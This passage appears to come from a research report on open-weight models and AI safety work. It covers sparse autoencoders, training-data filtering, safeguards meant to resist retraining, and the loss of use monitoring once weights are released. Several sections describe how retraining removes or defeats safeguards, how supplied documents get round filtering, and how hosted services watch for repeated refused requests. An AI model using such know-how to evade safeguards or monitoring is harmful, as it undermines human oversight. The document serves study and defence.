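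*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are currently unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. That seems too strict for tests of behaviour, since a warning about a widely used model is valuable even if nobody can repeat the test next year. The case against closed models is much stronger for research on a model's internals, which requires access to them. Even with open weights, though, many researchers lack the hardware and skills to run a large model.

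Weights also reveal little about how a developer made the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) treats access to training methods, code, data and internal test results as a separate category, which helps auditors decide what to test.

### Gemma Scope and the study of internals

A single number in a model's activations often responds to several unrelated subjects, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate these concepts. It describes each set of activations using a much larger list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. One autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model represents 4,096 numbers with at most 100 features from a list of about 65,000. Researchers label a feature, for example as "online scams", by looking at which texts activate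 it.

They can also strengthen or suppress a feature while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + α × feature direction

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that slipped into Chinese while answering an English question. The team found a highly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

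Google DeepMind has published the best-known tools of this kind. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third, because most researchers outside industry can't afford to train a full set. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it.

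According to Google DeepMind, the first set helped researchers study why models make things up, find secret information stored in a model, and train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the second to examine how fine-tuning changes a model.

Large labs were already using sparse autoencoders on their own models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work from 2024, applied them to Anthropic's closed Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded both to discussions of security flaws and to code containing them. But outsiders had helped to develop the method. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of fully open models from the non-profit EleutherAI, at about the same time Anthropic tried it on a tiny model of its own.

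Alibaba has since adopted the method, with a 2026 release covering seven Qwen models. In experiments, the team also used features during training to reduce language mixing and endless repetition, but this doesn't establish that Alibaba trains its released models this way. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) credits Gemma Scope as an important resource and adds a separate set for three Qwen3 chat models.

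This research needs the model's weights but not its original training data, since outsiders can run any suitable public text through the model. Alibaba used its own training data, which might give better features.

### Filtering dangerous material from training data

A model never trained on text about a dangerous subject should be harder to misuse than one trained to refuse questions about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on public data, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

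Their filter first searched each document for words from a list. In one version, a small language model then checked the documents that contained at least two of those words and let harmless ones back in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about biology relevant to weapons, with no noticeable loss of general ability. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on related text, more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

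O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone provided it, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood every attack.

Large labs were already filtering their training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for its open models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they measured success.

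Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering reduced a model's score on questions related to weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Chen, Tucker and colleagues left retraining to future work and pointed to O'Brien and colleagues' results. The outside group's contribution was therefore to test whether the protection lasts and to publish the models for others to examine, not to invent filtering.

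In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) refined the method by removing individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about a thirtieth of the computing power. Rathi works at both Anthropic and Stanford, so this was only partly outside research.

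Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of scientific knowledge and poorly for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. They also report that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers of biology models have adopted the general idea. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins. No large language-model lab appears to have announced using O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

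Testing a new filter for training data requires the data and enough computing power to train a model again. Finished weights aren't enough, so even a generous open-weight release from Meta would not have made the *Deep Ignorance* experiment possible.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Researchers have also tried to make finished open models resist retraining, usually starting from a large firm's weights, with poor results. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of steps of retraining, but in independent tests even the best have lasted only several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested five published safeguards built on Meta's Llama 3 8B and found them largely unsuccessful.

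Methods that act during the original training have done better. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL, also used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of a public collection of web text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they then took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how much medical text each model later had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

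| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little effect on the models' general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the number used in the largest model's original training. The numbers also can't be compared directly with those from *Deep Ignorance*, which measured answers to exam questions. A model may get better at predicting medical articles well before it can answer questions about them.

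Anthropic has worked with the company AE Studio on a related method, described in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The method gives a model a removable module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates only the virology module, so a developer can later remove that knowledge by deleting the module. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, knowledge removed this way was about as hard to restore through retraining as knowledge filtered out of the training data. Anthropic has not used the method in any production Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

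Open weights are least useful for developing durable safeguards, which is where outsiders most need new methods. Outsiders can add safeguards to a finished model, but it is very hard to remove what the model already knows. The more durable methods need training data and a new training run, which a university can do only at small scale. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on five chips, whereas Mistral used 4,000 for Large 4.

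### How different are the outsiders' methods?

Research on model internals has become more varied in its questions than in its methods. Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and many outsiders use sparse autoencoders, so a weakness in the technique could mislead all of them. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google's team has given basic research on such tools a lower priority, although it hopes others will still find them useful. Google's free tools may therefore keep outsiders working on a method that Google now considers less promising.

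In data filtering, outsiders used the same basic method as large labs and mainly added evidence. They published details the labs had kept private and showed that the protection from filtering could outlast safeguards added later. This is valuable because another lab can copy a published filter and check whether it works.

Durable safeguards add more variety because they are meant to keep working after someone retrains the model. A company with a closed model can screen requests and keep its weights secure, so it has less reason to prepare for retraining. Open releases made retraining a practical problem, and outsiders began to work on it. Anthropic's interest suggests that the results may also be useful for closed models. For example, a lab could offer one version of a model to vetted virologists and another to everyone else.

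Large firms' open models also served as tools in this research. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 to compile the list of words for their filter. But they used Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write some of their test questions, so a paid service could probably have compiled the list too.

### Do the findings hold for the strongest models?

Some patterns of behaviour carry over from open models to closed ones. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five open models, with 12 to 70 billion parameters, on harmful requests in seven areas. Five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied less often overall, but they complied most often in the same areas as the open models. This doesn't show whether a safety method developed on a small model will work on a large one.

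Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which shows that the method can work on a commercial model. However, the individual features don't transfer between models, so a lab has to train new autoencoders for each model and work out what the features mean.

In experiments, filtering, DETER and Anthropic's removable modules all became more effective as models grew, but the largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Muse Spark Open's 816 billion. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, will need much more thorough filtering. Stronger models are also better at using search tools, which can supply the knowledge that filtering removed.

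The results of a method developed on one family of open models may also depend on that family, as happened with Qwen and random rewards.

### What happens when firms stop publishing

Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that only selected partners could connect their own programs to it. In October, Lambert wrote that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one.

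Most researchers had switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's long before Meta's retreat. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert listed the open-weight models that have been important for research. All those released before September 2024 came from Meta, and all those released since came from Alibaba. Meta's retreat therefore didn't cut researchers off from open models, because most could continue with Alibaba's Qwen.

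The gap did more damage to research on how Western labs make their strongest models safe. Researchers could study refusals in Kimi K3, but a Chinese lab may have trained its model to refuse different requests in a different way. Older American models such as gpt-oss were still available but became less representative of current ones.

How much researchers depend on large firms varies with the method:

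- **Studying internals.** This work depends heavily on a few publishers. Gemma Scope works only with Gemma, so researchers who switch to another model need new tools as well as new weights. Few outsiders could pay for a set as large as Google's.
- **Adding safeguards to a finished model.** Any capable open model will do, so researchers can change publishers fairly easily.
- **Filtering and safeguards during training.** These need public data and computing power more than a firm's weights. But the *Deep Ignorance* team relied on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave, which is another kind of dependence.

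### What a release takes away

The main argument against relying on open weights for safety research is that publishing a model's weights makes some safety methods impossible. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, but it can't recall gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report has more than three million downloads a month. People can also remove an open model's safeguards, and developers have published thousands of text models retrained to do this. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

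The publisher also can no longer monitor how people use the model. Meta uses automated systems to look for unexpected problems in traffic to its own Muse Spark service. It can't do this when someone runs Muse Spark Open on another company's machines. The operator of a hosted service might notice that one customer has sent 500 versions of the same refused request and close the account, but there may be no one monitoring a downloaded model.

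Durable safeguards replace only part of this protection. Filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it can't stop the model from using dangerous information in a document that someone supplies. Monitoring might catch this use on a hosted service. The weakness is most serious in downloaded models because the publisher can't add monitoring later.

Developers can reduce the loss by releasing a model in stages, as Mistral did when it let outsiders test Large 4 before publishing the weights. Researchers are also developing ways to tell whether one model descends from another, which could show how far a release has spread but not what people ask it to do. Developers could also give weights only to approved researchers, but when Meta tried this with the first LLaMA in 2023, copies soon spread online.

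Closed services still monitor use after a release, but the loss of monitoring grows as customers move to unmonitored copies and as the published models become more dangerous. Most of the research described here used models with no more than 27 billion parameters, so a firm could support much of it without publishing its strongest model. But some safety problems appear only in larger models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, which smaller releases could not have done.
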